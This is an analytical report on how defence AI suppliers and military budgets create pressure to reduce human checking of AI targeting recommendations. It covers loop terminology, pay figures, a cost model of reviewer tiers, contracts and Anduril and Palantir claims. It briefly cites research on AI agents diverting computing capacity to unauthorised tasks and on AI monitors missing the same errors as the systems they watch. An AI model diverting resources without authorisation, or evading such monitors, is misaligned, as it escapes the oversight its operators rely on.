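# Defence AI suppliers and the pressure to save money by removing people from decisions

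## People, decision loops and the firms that sell defence AI

Armed forces are among the largest employers in any country that has them. The United States alone has about 1.3 million people on active duty. Much of their work is handling information: reading intelligence, planning movements, tracking supplies, choosing what to attack. For about a decade, firms have been selling militaries AI that does parts of this work, often promising that the customer will need fewer staff for the same job. These staff are part of a *decision loop*, the sequence of gathering information, choosing, approving and carrying out an action, and then checking the result. When the action is a missile strike, removing a person from the loop may remove the one who would have caught a mistake.

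People in the trade use nearly the same words to describe how AI could save money by removing people from decisions, but they disagree about whether it should. In January 2025 Al Bowman, who runs the government and defence business of the British AI company Mind Foundry, warned on the trade site Defence Online that organisations increasingly look to AI as a way to "cut people out of the loop and save on costs". Two months later Major General Rupert Jones, a retired British Army officer, spoke in favour of this, telling a conference panel that AI "takes humans out of the loop, frees up money", according to Computer Weekly's *Military AI caught in tension between speed and control*.

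Bowman was writing about organisations in general before he turned to defence, and his company sells the kind of AI he prefers, which advises people but leaves the decision to them. Jones was talking about the back office, the administration behind the fighting units, and wanted the savings spent on front-line equipment. Neither man was describing cuts to targeting staff to save wages. But Jones also advised British forces to start with AI in the back office, gain confidence there and then move on to harder uses, including autonomous weapons.

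### One strike in six steps

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for a research centre at Georgetown University, describes exercises in which the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps rehearses a strike from beginning to end. The soldiers identify possible targets, locate them, select the lawful and valid ones, prioritise those, assign them to firing units, and fire. American doctrine has six steps, according to Sandboxx News' *What is a kill chain and why it matters for modern militaries*: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The Army exercise list is more useful here because it includes the legal filter as a separate step. However, it ends when the soldiers fire, and a full decision loop also includes finding out what they hit.

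Suppose a satellite image shows a long vehicle under netting beside a farmhouse. An analyst has to identify it as a rocket launcher rather than a grain lorry. Somebody then locates it precisely enough for a missile and keeps watching in case it drives off. Intelligence officers and a military lawyer filter the candidate targets, and some drop out. For the launcher, they ask whether it belongs to the enemy, who is in the farmhouse, and whether the likely harm to those people would be excessive relative to the military gain. The staff prioritise the remaining targets by what the commander wants to achieve that day. A fires officer assigns the launcher to a unit within range that has a munition small enough to spare the house, and a crew fires. The staff who find, check, prioritise and assign targets for a commander are called a *targeting cell*.

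This list has no separate step for approval. In the manual process Probasco describes, staff seek permission, match a munition to the target and then receive permission. The commander therefore approves late in the process, relying on work that other people have already done.

AI tools are now used in nearly all of that work. In *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a 2026 commentary for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, Pia Hüsch, Prerana Joshi and Noah Sylvia list tools that fuse intelligence, spot and classify objects, rank courses of action, match weapons to targets and assess the damage afterwards. They also list tools that estimate collateral damage, a task that belongs to the legal filter. The machine's share of each task varies, and they say the degree of human oversight in the recent US strikes on Iran remains unclear.

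Four terms describe how much of the decision is left to a person. With a *human in the loop*, the system cannot act until a person approves, so the launcher is not struck without that approval. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts unless a supervising person stops it, so the strike might go ahead after a minute unless the officer on watch cancelled it. A *decision-support system* is software that finds, ranks or recommends options but leaves the formal decision to a person. One example is the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI-supported targeting and command software. An *autonomous weapon*, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. A drone sent to circle the valley and attack any launcher it recognised would be one. The terms can overlap, since an autonomous drone would also have a human on the loop if its crew could still recall it.

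The British government has preferred a scale of five levels, from "human operated" to "highly autonomous". The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) set out the scale and made the right amount of oversight depend on the system, the mission and the setting. Neither the scale nor the loop terms specify how many people do the checking or how much time they have to do it.

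### Three changes that share a name

"Taking people out of the loop" can mean that software takes over the preparation. An analyst who used to look through 500 images now looks only at the 20 that the software has flagged, and the later steps stay the same. The danger is that nobody sees a launcher or a school that appears in one of the 480 unopened images. The change can also give people more time to examine the 20 flagged ones.

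Removing people from decisions can mean cutting the staff who check them. Suppose a cell puts forward six targets an hour and has four members who only verify targets. Each target then gets forty minutes of one person's attention. If only one checker remains and software raises the *throughput*, the number of decisions the staff completes in a given time, to thirty targets an hour, that falls to two minutes.

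It can also mean dropping the approval, so that nobody has to say yes. Keith Dear of the technology company Fujitsu argued for this on the same panel as Jones. Once a machine does better than soldiers at identifying targets and applying the laws of war, he said, it becomes unethical to withhold the authority from it, and as warfare speeds up, insisting on a person in the loop is "a choice to lose". His argument did not involve cost. It depends on machines outperforming soldiers at these tasks, which Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, was not ready to assume. She told the panel that many of today's systems are not very good, and that replacing a human decision-maker would take extremely reliable data that somebody always keeps current.

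Dropping the approval is at least visible, because it changes which definition the system falls under and triggers whatever rules a country has about human judgement. Reducing the checks leaves the definition unchanged. In the example with one checker, the commander still approves every strike, so there is a human in the loop, and the software still only recommends, so it is still a decision-support system. But the person who would have rung someone to ask about the farmhouse is gone. The commander cannot make up for that loss from a screen, because the evidence on the screen comes from the same process that produced the recommendation. Bowman describes a person in this position as an "arbiter or box ticker".

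Schwarz also argues that people trust a machine's answer more when they have little time to overrule it and cannot form a full picture of their own. This is a form of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. She made this argument on a panel and was not reporting measurements.

However, one checker with good software might catch more errors than four tired people with binders, and a force could use the hours saved on preparation for more careful verification. That depends on how well the software checks and how commanders use the spare time. A commander under pressure to hit more targets could easily use it for additional strikes instead.

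Human checks can also weaken without new software. Hüsch and her colleagues write that the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed nearly 200 civilians, appears to have resulted from faulty historical data, and that the gutting of the US military's arrangements for limiting civilian harm probably made matters worse. They think AI tools almost certainly had some part in preparing the strike, but they class the error as human. This is an outside interpretation, not the finding of an investigation. If it is right, the checking failed while the formal chain of command stayed in place.

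### The sellers and how they earn

A *supplier* here is any firm that sells AI to the military, whether it makes missiles or chatbots. The two forms of contract that matter most are fixed-price and cost-plus. Under a *fixed-price contract*, the government pays an agreed sum whatever the work costs the supplier. Under a *cost-plus contract*, it repays the supplier's costs and adds a fee. If a supplier builds a planning tool for $8 million under a $10 million fixed-price contract, it keeps the remaining $2 million. Under a cost-plus contract, the government would repay the $8 million and add the fee.

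The established arms makers, such as Lockheed Martin, RTX and BAE Systems, work under both cost-plus and fixed-price contracts. Governments tend to use cost-plus for development that nobody can price in advance, and fixed prices once production is stable. Palantir, the American data company that built much of Maven, mainly sells licences and subscriptions for software it already owns, along with help from its engineers. Anduril and Shield AI in the United States and Helsing in Germany are younger, venture-backed firms that make drones and the software that flies them. They prefer to develop a product with investors' money and then sell it at a set price, though they also take government development money. The AI laboratories license general-purpose models that they also sell to other customers. RUSI puts the Pentagon's 2025 contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI at $800 million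 in total.

One product can involve most of these at once. According to press reports that RUSI cites, US forces used Anthropic's model Claude inside Palantir's Maven, which runs on Amazon's cloud. Probasco counted at least 21 software and AI companies that had worked on Maven, and her interviewees thought the number might be as high as 70. The contractor ECS Federal brought them in and dropped them as the soldiers' needs changed. So a firm that promises a system will do the work of a larger staff may have built only part of that system.

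The customer pays the soldiers whose work the product takes over, and neither type of contract currently gives the supplier a share of the wages saved.

### What people cost

The latest American figures are in the *Overview* (2026) of the fiscal 2027 budget request from the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense. The latest British figures are in the Ministry of Defence's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026), and the ministry's *MOD departmental resources* (2026) has official statistics for the year before.

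| Country and year | Spending on people | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, fiscal 2025, actual | $185.5bn | $861.9bn | 21.5% |
| US, fiscal 2026, enacted | $196.9bn | $1,009.1bn | 19.5% |
| US, fiscal 2027, requested | $205.1bn | $1,450.0bn | 14.1% |
| UK, 2024–25 | £15.8bn | £60.2bn | 26% |
| UK, 2025–26 | £14.7bn | £62.0bn | 24% |

The American rows cover only the account for uniformed personnel. Civilian pay comes out of other accounts, so the true share is higher. The share falls to 14% because everything else in the budget is growing faster, including $58.5 billion for AI and networked command systems and $54 billion for autonomous and remotely operated machines. The department still wants to spend about $20 billion more on personnel in 2027 than it did in 2025, and to have 40,100 more active-duty troops than Congress authorised for 2026. The request includes $350 billion from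 a separate bill that Congress had not yet passed when the department published the request. Without that money, the share would be 18.6%.

The British drop from 26% to 24% is no better evidence of a cut. The ministry's 2025–26 breakdown lists nuclear and administrative spending separately, and those lines probably include some staff costs. Britain does spend a smaller share of its defence budget on personnel than many other countries, according to the Institute for Fiscal Studies chapter *UK defence spending* (2025). Such comparisons can mislead if they mix national and NATO figures, because NATO (2025) counts the pensions of retired personnel as personnel spending, which produces different shares.

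A force that spends roughly a fifth to a quarter of its budget on pay would save a little over 2% of that budget by cutting a tenth of its people. Targeting cells account for very little of the pay bill. A finance ministry looking to save on wages would start with administration, supply, maintenance and training, which fits what Jones said about the back office.

### Cost, shortage and speed

Saving money is only one reason to want fewer people in a decision loop. When an armed force removes people for that reason, it abolishes their posts, and the saving should appear in its accounts. The pressure to save can be severe. According to the Institute for Government, the British defence secretary, John Healey, resigned on 11 June 2026 because he thought the government was not funding its defence plans. The ministry has since announced a £15 billion increase in its spending power over four years.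 Jones's proposal was also meant to save money, although he wanted to move it within the defence budget rather than hand it back.

A force that is short of people has a different problem from one that is trying to save money. If it can't find anyone suitable for a post, software that does the work saves no wages, because nobody was being paid. The Ministry of Defence counts "workforce capacity and skills" among the principal risks it monitors. An overall shortage is less evident in the United States at present, where the Department of War expected to finish fiscal 2026 with about 19,000 more active troops than Congress had authorised. It could still be short of analysts or software engineers.

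Speed is the motive officers mention most readily when discussing combat. Jones called decision-making a race against the adversary, in which a quick imperfect choice can beat a slow good one. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, quote Admiral Brad Cooper, who wrote in March 2026 that people will always make the final decision on what to shoot, while AI turns work that took hours or even days into seconds. His statement doesn't specify how much checking remains before that final decision. A force that uses AI to work faster may keep every post it has and strike more targets. RUSI mentions claims that the US military hit over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran.

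The same result can serve all three motives. The best-known result in this market is that a cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of one with more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Probasco reports it as a gain in efficiency. In Sandboxx News' *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*, Chad Wahlquist of Palantir describes it as 2,000 intelligence officers becoming 20, "in rapid succession". A treasury official could read it as 1,980 salaries saved, a recruiter as 1,980 posts that no longer need filling, and a commander as a chance to run many such cells at once. Only the units' staffing and pay records could show whether any posts were cut.

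## Why a buyer or a seller gains from removing people

Economic theory can show when a military would want to cut posts, and why its suppliers might want the same thing.

Suppose an armed force employs n reviewers to check the targets that a machine proposes, and pays each of them a wage w. Some wrong targets still get past them. Call the number that do E(n), because it depends on how many reviewers there are, and let L be the harm each one does, expressed in money. The cost to society as a whole is then

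wn + L·E(n)

The armed force is the buyer of the machine, and it bears only a share s of the harm. Its own cost is

wn + s·L·E(n)

Society gains from hiring another reviewer as long as the harm from the errors that person would catch exceeds the wage. The buyer makes the same comparison but first multiplies the harm by s. If s is 1, the buyer hires the right number of reviewers. If s is a tenth, it hires too few, because each reviewer must prevent ten times as much harm to justify the wage.

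Checking also gets harder as it goes on. In the model in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), the first checks catch the obvious errors, while deeper ones require someone to redo the work independently, compare it with outside sources or consult an expert. A buyer with a small s would therefore tend to keep the quick first checks and cut the slow expert ones.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, reach the same result for companies that deploy AI agents. As a company's share of the harm falls towards zero, so does the effort it puts into checking. The paper lists defence with health care and finance as fields where failure is harmful enough, or regulation strict enough, for organisations to pay for expert checkers. This is an assumption in a theoretical paper, and in defence it holds better for some mistakes than for others.

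### Who bears the rest of the harm

If bad coordinates lead an artillery battery to shell its own infantry, the force bears nearly all the harm and s is close to 1. The same is true when software orders the wrong spare parts. But if a strike kills a family in a farmhouse, the family bears most of the harm. The government of an ally that hosts the troops may also face protests or lose votes.

US payments to civilians give a rough idea of how small the buyer's share can be. According to the Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026), American operations in 2025 killed 153 civilians and injured 243, all in three air strikes in Yemen. The department decided in each case that a condolence payment was not appropriate. The legal affairs site Lawfare counted 1,580 such payments from 2015 to 2019, worth just under $4.9 million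 in total, or about $3,100 each. They covered damaged property as well as injuries and deaths. According to Just Security's *For Another Year, DoD Fails to Make Condolence Payments* (2024), the military made no payments in 2020, one in 2021 and none in 2022, although Congress had authorised $3 million a year.

These figures don't show that AI was involved or that anybody made a mistake, since the law of war permits some expected civilian harm. The military also has reasons besides these payments to avoid harming civilians. The Department of War says that limiting civilian casualties helps to keep the support of partner governments and local people. A bad strike also wastes a munition and can end a career.

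Some of the cost also falls on later budgets. The same annual report adds eight civilian deaths from an operation in Iraq in January 2018 and one from a strike in Somalia that April. An official who had cut reviewers in 2018 would have had seven years of savings, and probably changed jobs, before those deaths were counted. Catalini and colleagues also note that junior staff learn to judge by doing routine work, so an organisation that automates it ends up with fewer people able to check the machine. A military that cuts its junior analysts this year may in ten years have nobody to promote into the checking jobs.

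### A second tier of reviewers

The numbers in this example are invented. A machine nominates 20,000 targets a year, and 400 of them (2%) are wrong. A first reviewer checks every nomination and catches 80% of the errors, so 80 get through. The force can add a second tier of ten reviewers at $150,000 each, or $1.5 million a year.

| Second tier | Errors it catches | Errors still passing | Cost per error caught |
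|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 80 | n/a |
| Catches 80% of what is left | 64 | 16 | about $23,400 |
| Repeats the first reviewer's mistakes and catches 20% | 16 | 64 | about $93,800 |

Suppose the second tier costs $1.5 million a year and catches 64 errors, each of which would do $200,000 of harm, and the force bears a tenth of that harm. The tier prevents $12.8 million of harm, but only $1.28 million of it would fall on the force. The force therefore abolishes the tier and is $220,000 a year better off, while society as a whole is $11.3 million worse off. Nobody in the force has to be callous or bad at arithmetic, because the budget holder counts only the costs that reach the budget.

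However, some checks are worth cutting. Suppose the machine chooses places for a drone to photograph, and each wrong choice wastes $50,000 of flying time, all paid for by the force. A second tier that catches 64 errors saves $3.2 million and pays for itself. One that catches 16 saves $800,000 but costs $1.5 million, so the force should drop it or change how it works.

The two tiers differ in what the second reviewer looks at. A reviewer who starts from a different source, such as a more recent photograph, is more likely to find what the first one missed. Adding people who study the same screen would make the staffing table look safer but would do little to catch more errors.

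*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), by the economist Gabor Pinter of the Bank for International Settlements, gives another reason not to treat all checking as good. It considers companies whose AI agents may divert computing capacity to unauthorised tasks. When every company spends more on verification, wages rise, useful AI work becomes less profitable, and the agents have more reason to divert capacity again. Extra verification therefore does not always leave people better off, though moving a little money from AI capacity to verification can. The wage effect works through a whole economy and hardly applies to a targeting cell. The result about moving money is easier to apply to defence, since a force could buy a slightly smaller system and spend the difference on people to check it.

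An average harm per error also doesn't show how much the harm varies. Most of the 80 errors might be strikes on empty sheds, and one might be a strike on a school. A second tier that catches only 16 errors would still be worth having if it reliably caught the strike on the school.

### What the supplier can charge

Now suppose the rules require a second check, so the force can replace those ten people but can't just remove them. A supplier offers software to do their job. If it catches the same 64 errors, the force gains at any price below $1.5 million a year. That limit depends on the ten people's pay, not on what the software cost to write, although competition between suppliers should push the price down.

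A force may also buy software that catches nothing, if the software satisfies the rule. A force that bears a tenth of the harm would pay up to $220,000 for it, because the force saves $1.5 million in pay and bears $1.28 million in extra harm. A force that bore none of the harm would pay as much for it as for software that worked. Suppliers then have little reason to spend money improving the software. Catalini and colleagues expect the same problem in civilian markets, where cheap unaudited products would crowd out good ones when buyers cannot tell checked output from unchecked output. They expect suppliers to compete by insuring their results if somebody has to pay for failures. Defence contractors are partly immune from lawsuits, so they have less reason to do this.

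A licence charged per user, by contrast, earns the supplier more when more people use the product, including some who may not need it. At $20,000 a year per user, the ten reviewers bring in $200,000, which falls to $40,000 if the force keeps only two. A flat subscription for a whole headquarters gives the supplier no direct interest in how many people use the product. Catalini and colleagues think that AI companies in general are moving from selling software to selling finished work, which would bring the price closer to the wages it replaces.

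Promising savings is an awkward way to sell to defence buyers, because the buyer may not keep the money. An American headquarters that replaces soldiers with software does not get their wages to spend, because those come out of a separate account. The promise of a smaller pay bill should appeal more to a finance ministry or a legislature than to the commander who will use the product.

### Fixed price and cost-plus

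The form of contract matters most when the supplier employs the people who do the checking. These staff may test the software, correct its labels or watch for faults once it is running. Under a fixed-price contract, a supplier that spends $1 million a year on them keeps that money if it lets them go, provided the software still meets the written terms. Under a cost-plus contract, the government reimburses their wages, so the supplier gains nothing by cutting them and may keep more of them than the work needs.

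*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) is the classic treatment of this problem. In its model, the manager of a public service can put effort into raising quality or into cutting costs, and cutting costs lowers quality to some extent. No contract can specify quality completely. A private contractor keeps the money it saves and ignores the loss of quality, so it cuts costs too far. A government employee needs approval for changes and keeps only part of the gain, so the employee is slower both to cut costs and to improve quality.

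Hart and colleagues apply their argument mainly to prisons, where staff are also most of the cost. A company called ESMOR won a contract to run an immigration detention centre in New Jersey by bidding well below a competitor, partly by assuming lower wages. The contract specified the types of workers to hire, but still allowed guards whose experience was in guarding warehouse goods. ESMOR understaffed the centre and undertrained the guards. When a riot broke out in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. Hart and colleagues also cite Tennessee, where a private prison reported 214 injuries over fifteen months and two state prisons reported 21 and 51. The state thought that differences in reporting might explain some of the gap. Hart and colleagues call the evidence unsystematic, and it is about prisons in the 1990s, but it shows how a supplier can save on people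 while keeping to most of a contract.

"The Proper Scope of Government" argues that contracting out is less risky for weapons, because a government can specify how far a missile must fly and then test it, and private firms have strong reasons to invent better ones. But it argues that the armed forces themselves should stay in public hands. AI for targeting shares features with both. A buyer can require the software to find 90% of the launchers in a set of test images, but it is much harder to specify that somebody will consider whether a nearby farmhouse has civilians in it.

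Hart and colleagues give hospitals as an example of a service that changed from one form of payment to another. American private hospitals used to be paid on a cost-plus basis, which proved extremely expensive. Insurers and government then moved towards fixed fees, and people began to worry about the quality of care. They did not model cost-plus contracts, so this is an observation rather than a result. A defence ministry faces much the same choice, since it may pay for idle checkers under a cost-plus contract or find out too late that a fixed-price supplier employed none.

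AI firms tend to dislike detailed specifications and the accompanying procedures. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne, 2023) concludes from surveys and interviews that they prefer agreements they can negotiate, adjust as they go and sign quickly. Flexible terms let a buyer add checks when a problem appears, but they also leave more unspecified at the start. In Hart's model, a contractor cuts costs on the things the contract doesn't specify.

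### Investors who need fast growth

Venture capital adds pressure on the newer suppliers. A venture fund pools money from pension funds, insurers and rich individuals, buys stakes in young companies, and aims to sell them at a large profit within about ten years. Most of the companies disappoint, so the few winners have to make up for the rest. About 6% of deals produce 60% of the returns, according to Schwarz (2025) in *From blitzkrieg to blitzscaling*.

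Investors find it harder to make a large return on a defence start-up than on a software one. A larger company might buy a successful software start-up for ten or fifteen times what investors put in, while an arms maker normally pays one or two times what they put into a defence start-up. The alternative is to list on the stock market, but Schwarz writes that a defence start-up has to grow 50 or 100 times over to do that. It must also show progress every 12 to 18 months to raise the next round of money, but the Pentagon's usual contracts took 18 to 24 months to finalise.

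In Schwarz's account, investors and start-ups respond by promising too much and by trying to change their customer, the military. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz spent $1 million on lobbying in 2023, and more than 50 former Pentagon officials have gone to work for venture firms. Palantir sued the US Army in 2016, saying a competition had shut it out. It won the case and later secured the $823 million contract. The Pentagon has also made more use of "other transaction" agreements, which avoid the ordinary procurement rules, are faster and carry less oversight. Bowne wants Congress to widen the Pentagon's power to use them, while Schwarz sees them as a sign that the military is adapting to suit investors.

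Her argument is about speed and scale, but it also has a consequence for staffing. If a force had 5,000 analysts, a supplier charging $20,000 a year per user could earn at most $100 million a year from them. If its software could replace half of them, at $150,000 a post, it could earn up to $375 million a year. A company that has to grow fiftyfold will find the pay bill a much more attractive market than the software budget. Anduril once told investors that it would save taxpayers hundreds of billions of dollars a year. The investors may also sell their shares before anyone has audited the savings.

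This shows a motive, but Schwarz documents the lobbying better than its effect on any particular decision. Established arms makers lobby too, as she says. Venture money has an advantage for taxpayers, because investors bear the loss if a product developed with their money fails. American venture investment in defence start-ups rose from $16 billion in 2019 to $33 billion in 2022, and in Europe it rose by around 130% in 2025, according to Phenomenal World (2026).

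### Spending the savings on more decisions

A force that can do the same work with fewer people can also do more work with the same people. In the invented example, with only the first tier of reviewers, the machine now nominates 40,000 targets a year instead of 20,000, and nobody loses a job. If the reviewers still catch 80% of the errors, 160 get through instead of 80. If they catch only 70%, because they have half as long to check each target, 240 get through. The force has saved no money, but it has many more valid targets, which is why it bought the software.

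*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes the same choice in AI companies. Researchers who hand routine coding to a machine could spend the time saved on oversight or on building more capable systems. Meanwhile, the machines produce more code, experiments and decisions for somebody to review. The paper also points out that an organisation that can check this work may still choose not to because of the cost. It sets out possibilities and proposes ways to measure them, so it is not evidence of what militaries do.

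The chance of a rebound, where faster work leads to more work instead of savings, depends on the task. An army has the same number of soldiers to pay each month however fast its software runs, so a faster payroll office can only shrink or sit idle. A targeting cell in a war usually has more possible targets than it can examine, and its commander has every reason to ask it to examine more. Real savings are therefore more likely in the back office than in work where mistakes kill people, which is more likely to grow in volume.

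The rebound is a good objection to the claim that militaries buy AI to cut their pay bills, but a force whose pay records show no savings may still be giving each decision less attention. Finding out would require measuring how many minutes people spend reviewing each target.

### Rivalry without a profit motive

States might remove people from decisions even if no company profited from it. Catalini and colleagues model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. A country's security is its own AI capability minus its rival's, with the rival's multiplied by a number for how intense the rivalry is. If making AI safer slows it down, a country that pauses for safety falls behind, so neither pauses. This pressure does not depend on wages or prices, so a state arsenal with no shareholders would face it too.

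On a panel that Computer Weekly reported, Henry Gates of Helsing said Britain had to "move fast" to keep up with hostile states and have a say in how the world regulates autonomous weapons. Keith Dear, also on the panel, compared war to share trading, where computers now do most of the work because people are too slow.

The formula at the start leaves this out, because it has no penalty for delay. With one, a force may want fewer reviewers even if they work for nothing. A shortage of people would enter the formula as a limit on n that doesn't depend on savings or wages. The three motives would therefore lead to different cuts. A force worried about speed would remove people where seconds count, as in missile defence, but keep a lawyer who is reviewing a bridge it plans to bomb next week. A force that wants to save money would cut where staff are expensive and somebody else bears the harm,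 whether or not there is any hurry. A force that is short of people would leave posts empty and refill them when it finds recruits.

The rivalry argument depends on whether checking slows a force down. Some checks do, but a second reviewer can work on one target while the crew prepares for another, and checking might help a cell fight better by stopping it from wasting missiles on lorries.

Suppliers also help shape how dangerous the rival looks. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the American commission whose 2021 report on AI and national security mentions China 604 times. Schwarz notes that Schmidt held investments in military technology companies, and she thinks the threat is exaggerated. But an investor who stands to gain from a warning can still be right, and China's armed forces exist regardless of who chaired the commission. Rivalry probably explains much of the demand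 for fast weapons, but it does not explain why a supplier would offer to shrink a payroll office.

### Machines that make fewer mistakes

Dear's case for letting machines decide depends on them doing better than soldiers in tests. If they do, human checking is worth less. If the machine's error rate in the example fell from 2% to 0.5%, it would make 100 errors in 20,000 nominations, and the first reviewer would miss 20 of them. The good second tier would catch 16 of those at about $93,800 each, the same as the bad second tier cost per error caught at the 2% rate. A force that dropped the good second tier could then be making a sensible decision, depending on how much harm each error does.

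The gain disappears if the force uses the better machine to nominate four times as many targets, since 80 errors then get past the first reviewer again. The machine's errors may also be less scattered than those of tired people, because a machine that mistakes a certain kind of grain lorry for a rocket launcher will do so every time one appears.

Dear expects other machines to monitor AI systems: "It's an AI watching the AI." Catalini and colleagues are sceptical because two systems that learned from similar data or have a similar design will tend to miss the same things. The second check costs less, but the organisation will record it as successful when there has hardly been a check. Chan and colleagues are more hopeful because AI systems leave detailed logs and a monitoring program can watch them all day, which few employees would tolerate.

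A force can measure whether a machine makes fewer errors only if people find out afterwards what was really under the netting. In practice, the 2% in the example would come from reviewers who had checked a sample of the machine's nominations against other evidence. A force that has dismissed those reviewers will not notice if the figure rises to 4%.

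## What suppliers say their products save

Suppliers that want some of the money spent on pay have to persuade someone that their products will reduce that spending, and several have tried in product launches, earnings calls and testimony to Congress. Their claims are good evidence of what suppliers think buyers, investors and legislators want to hear, but not evidence that any armed force cut a post. Most also leave out details a buyer would need to check them, such as how many people did the work before and who measured the difference. Often it isn't clear whether the customer would spend less or get more output from the same staff.

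### Anduril's single operator

In May 2023 Anduril launched Lattice for Mission Autonomy, software that lets drones coordinate with one another while a person directs the group. Chris Brose, the company's chief strategy officer, told reporters that American unmanned formations "cost way too much" and had "way too many people inside of way too many loops", according to Defense One's *New Software Aims to Allow Fewer Troops to Manage More Drones*. Breaking Defense's *Anduril’s new tech could allow single operator to control ‘hundreds’* reports that Brian Schimpf, the chief executive, saw no technological limits and said one operator might control hundreds of machines.

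Brose seems to want a larger drone fleet, although he sounds here as if he wants to cut the pay bill. He went on to say that the existing way of working would not scale against China, which has four times as many people. Suppose a force flies ten drones, each with a crew of three. If one operator can handle ten drones, the force can keep its ten drones and free 29 people, or keep all 30 people and fly 300 drones. The remark about China only makes sense if the force does something close to the second, which leaves its pay bill unchanged but requires it to buy 290 more drones.

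Anduril compared its product with the crews of existing drones but did not say how large those crews are. Defense One explained that the bigger drones need people to fly them, operate the cameras and sensors, and analyse the intelligence. An operator who directs ten aircraft still receives ten sets of pictures, so the force may need as many analysts as before. Reporters at the launch saw a video simulation rather than a trial, and neither executive would say which government agencies, if any, were working with them on the software.

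Anduril mostly offered to automate flying and coordination. In the simulation, the software also indicated to the person watching whether an aircraft was hostile, which is part of identifying a target. Defense News reported that Schimpf promised effective systems with fewer people dedicated to oversight. That would mean fewer people checking the systems, though the wording is the reporter's, and the executives also said a human would still oversee the missions.

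Anduril's case for its product covered cost, manpower shortages, speed and safety. According to Defence Leaders' *Anduril Launches Software to Manage Teams of Autonomous Systems*, the company argued that manpower and budgets limit what Western militaries can do, and that missions with older drones are "manpower intensive, time consuming and often dangerous".

Anduril still offers one operator for many machines, but it gives fewer numbers, and its claims can't be checked against a staffing table. In 2024 the Pentagon chose Lattice for Replicator, its programme to field large numbers of cheap drones quickly. Lattice was meant to let an operator give tasks to a "team" of these drones, according to ASDNews' *DIU Selects Anduril to Enable Collaborative Autonomy* (2024). Anduril promised that an Army air-defence command system called IBCS-M would allow "a single operator to manage multiple threats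 simultaneously", with automated fire control and less load on the operator (DefenseScoop, 2025). An undated company profile, Built In's *Anduril Lattice Solutions*, describes one operator managing "a diverse array" of machines across air, land and sea.

Brose (2024) gave a House committee a fuller explanation in *Opening Statement of Christian Brose*. He said that militaries have few specially trained air defenders, so they buy expensive long-range sensors for those few people to operate. If software processes the sensor data, he said, a force can buy many cheaper sensors instead, and a lack of specialised operators no longer limits it. The saving in this example comes from the equipment, and nobody loses a job because the software makes up for operators the force never had. Most of his testimony was about making weapons cheaply and in large numbers.

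The Army has since bought Lattice on a much larger scale. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the Army's counter-drone task force placed an $87 million order in March 2026, the first under an agreement worth up to $20 billion over ten years. "There's no money attached to it," Anduril's president, Matthew Steckman, said of the $20 billion figure. The U.S. Army (2026) announced that the agreement would reduce administrative costs by consolidating its purchases from the company. This saving would come from procurement work and would not depend on reducing drone crews.

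### Palantir's tail and tooth

Palantir has come closer than Anduril to promising a specific saving. On a call with investors in November 2024, its executives cited the comparison of 20 people with 2,000 and credited it to the Georgetown study. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer, then said that customers could "automate the tail and liberate capital to reinvest in the tooth", according to MarketBeat's *Palantir Technologies Q3 2024 Earnings Call Transcript* (2024). The tooth is the fighting units, and the tail is the support behind them. Major General Jones wanted much the same for the British back office. But Sankar had just used a targeting cell as his example, and few soldiers would consider the people who choose targets part of the tail.

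Sankar also said that AI labour "means more than just saving money", and most of his examples were about speed. He said Palantir had cut the process for deciding whether American intelligence can go to allies from three days to three hours. This is elapsed time, and a file can spend most of three days in a queue. Sankar did not say how much of that time reviewers spent working on the file. If a reviewer used to read it for an hour and still does, the software has saved 69 hours of waiting and no labour. If the reviewer used to spend two days on it, people now do less of the checking.

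The Stack used the staffing comparison as a headline in *Palantir says AI means Pentagon can use 20 people instead of 2000* (2024). The article also mentions that US military leaders hope firing units using Maven will make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, which would mean more output rather than a smaller staff.

Palantir's more recent claims about defence are mostly about military advantage and use:

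- In August 2025 the company told investors that the ceiling on its Maven contract had risen by $795 million, and spoke of giving American forces "decisive advantages over our adversaries", according to AllMind AI's *PLTR Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2025).
- In February 2026 Sankar said use of Maven was at "all-time highs", as Fortune (2026) reported.
- He also told investors on an earnings call about a live-fire exercise in which Maven coordinated with drones, a remark quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Palantir CEO* (2026).
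- In June Alex Karp, the chief executive, said the main aim was to bring American fighters home safely, according to Asianet Newsable (2026).

On Palantir's earnings call for the second quarter of 2026, Sankar said more than 25,000 people were building applications on Maven "at the speed of war", but he gave no figure for military staff saved. According to StatementDog's transcript, *Palantir Technologies Inc. (PLTR) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), he also told investors that Palantir's revenue from the Pentagon was still less than a quarter of one per cent of the department's budget. Based on the total budget for fiscal 2026, that is less than about $2.5 billion a year. The account for uniformed personnel is nearly 80 times as large. Sankar did not make that comparison, but an investor could make it when judging how much room Palantir has to grow.

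Palantir does cite labour savings for its commercial customers. Revenue chief Ryan Taylor said on the November 2026 earnings call that McCarthy Building Companies, an American construction firm, will save 30,000 hours a year on contract language, according to 6ix's *Palantir Technologies (NASDAQ:PLTR) Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). At about 1,800 working hours a year, that equals about 17 full-time jobs, though Taylor did not say that anybody would leave. He also reported a preliminary 95% cost reduction at L3Harris, an established arms maker, from replacing one AI model with another. The company opens these calls by warning that its forward-looking statements "are not promises or guarantees".

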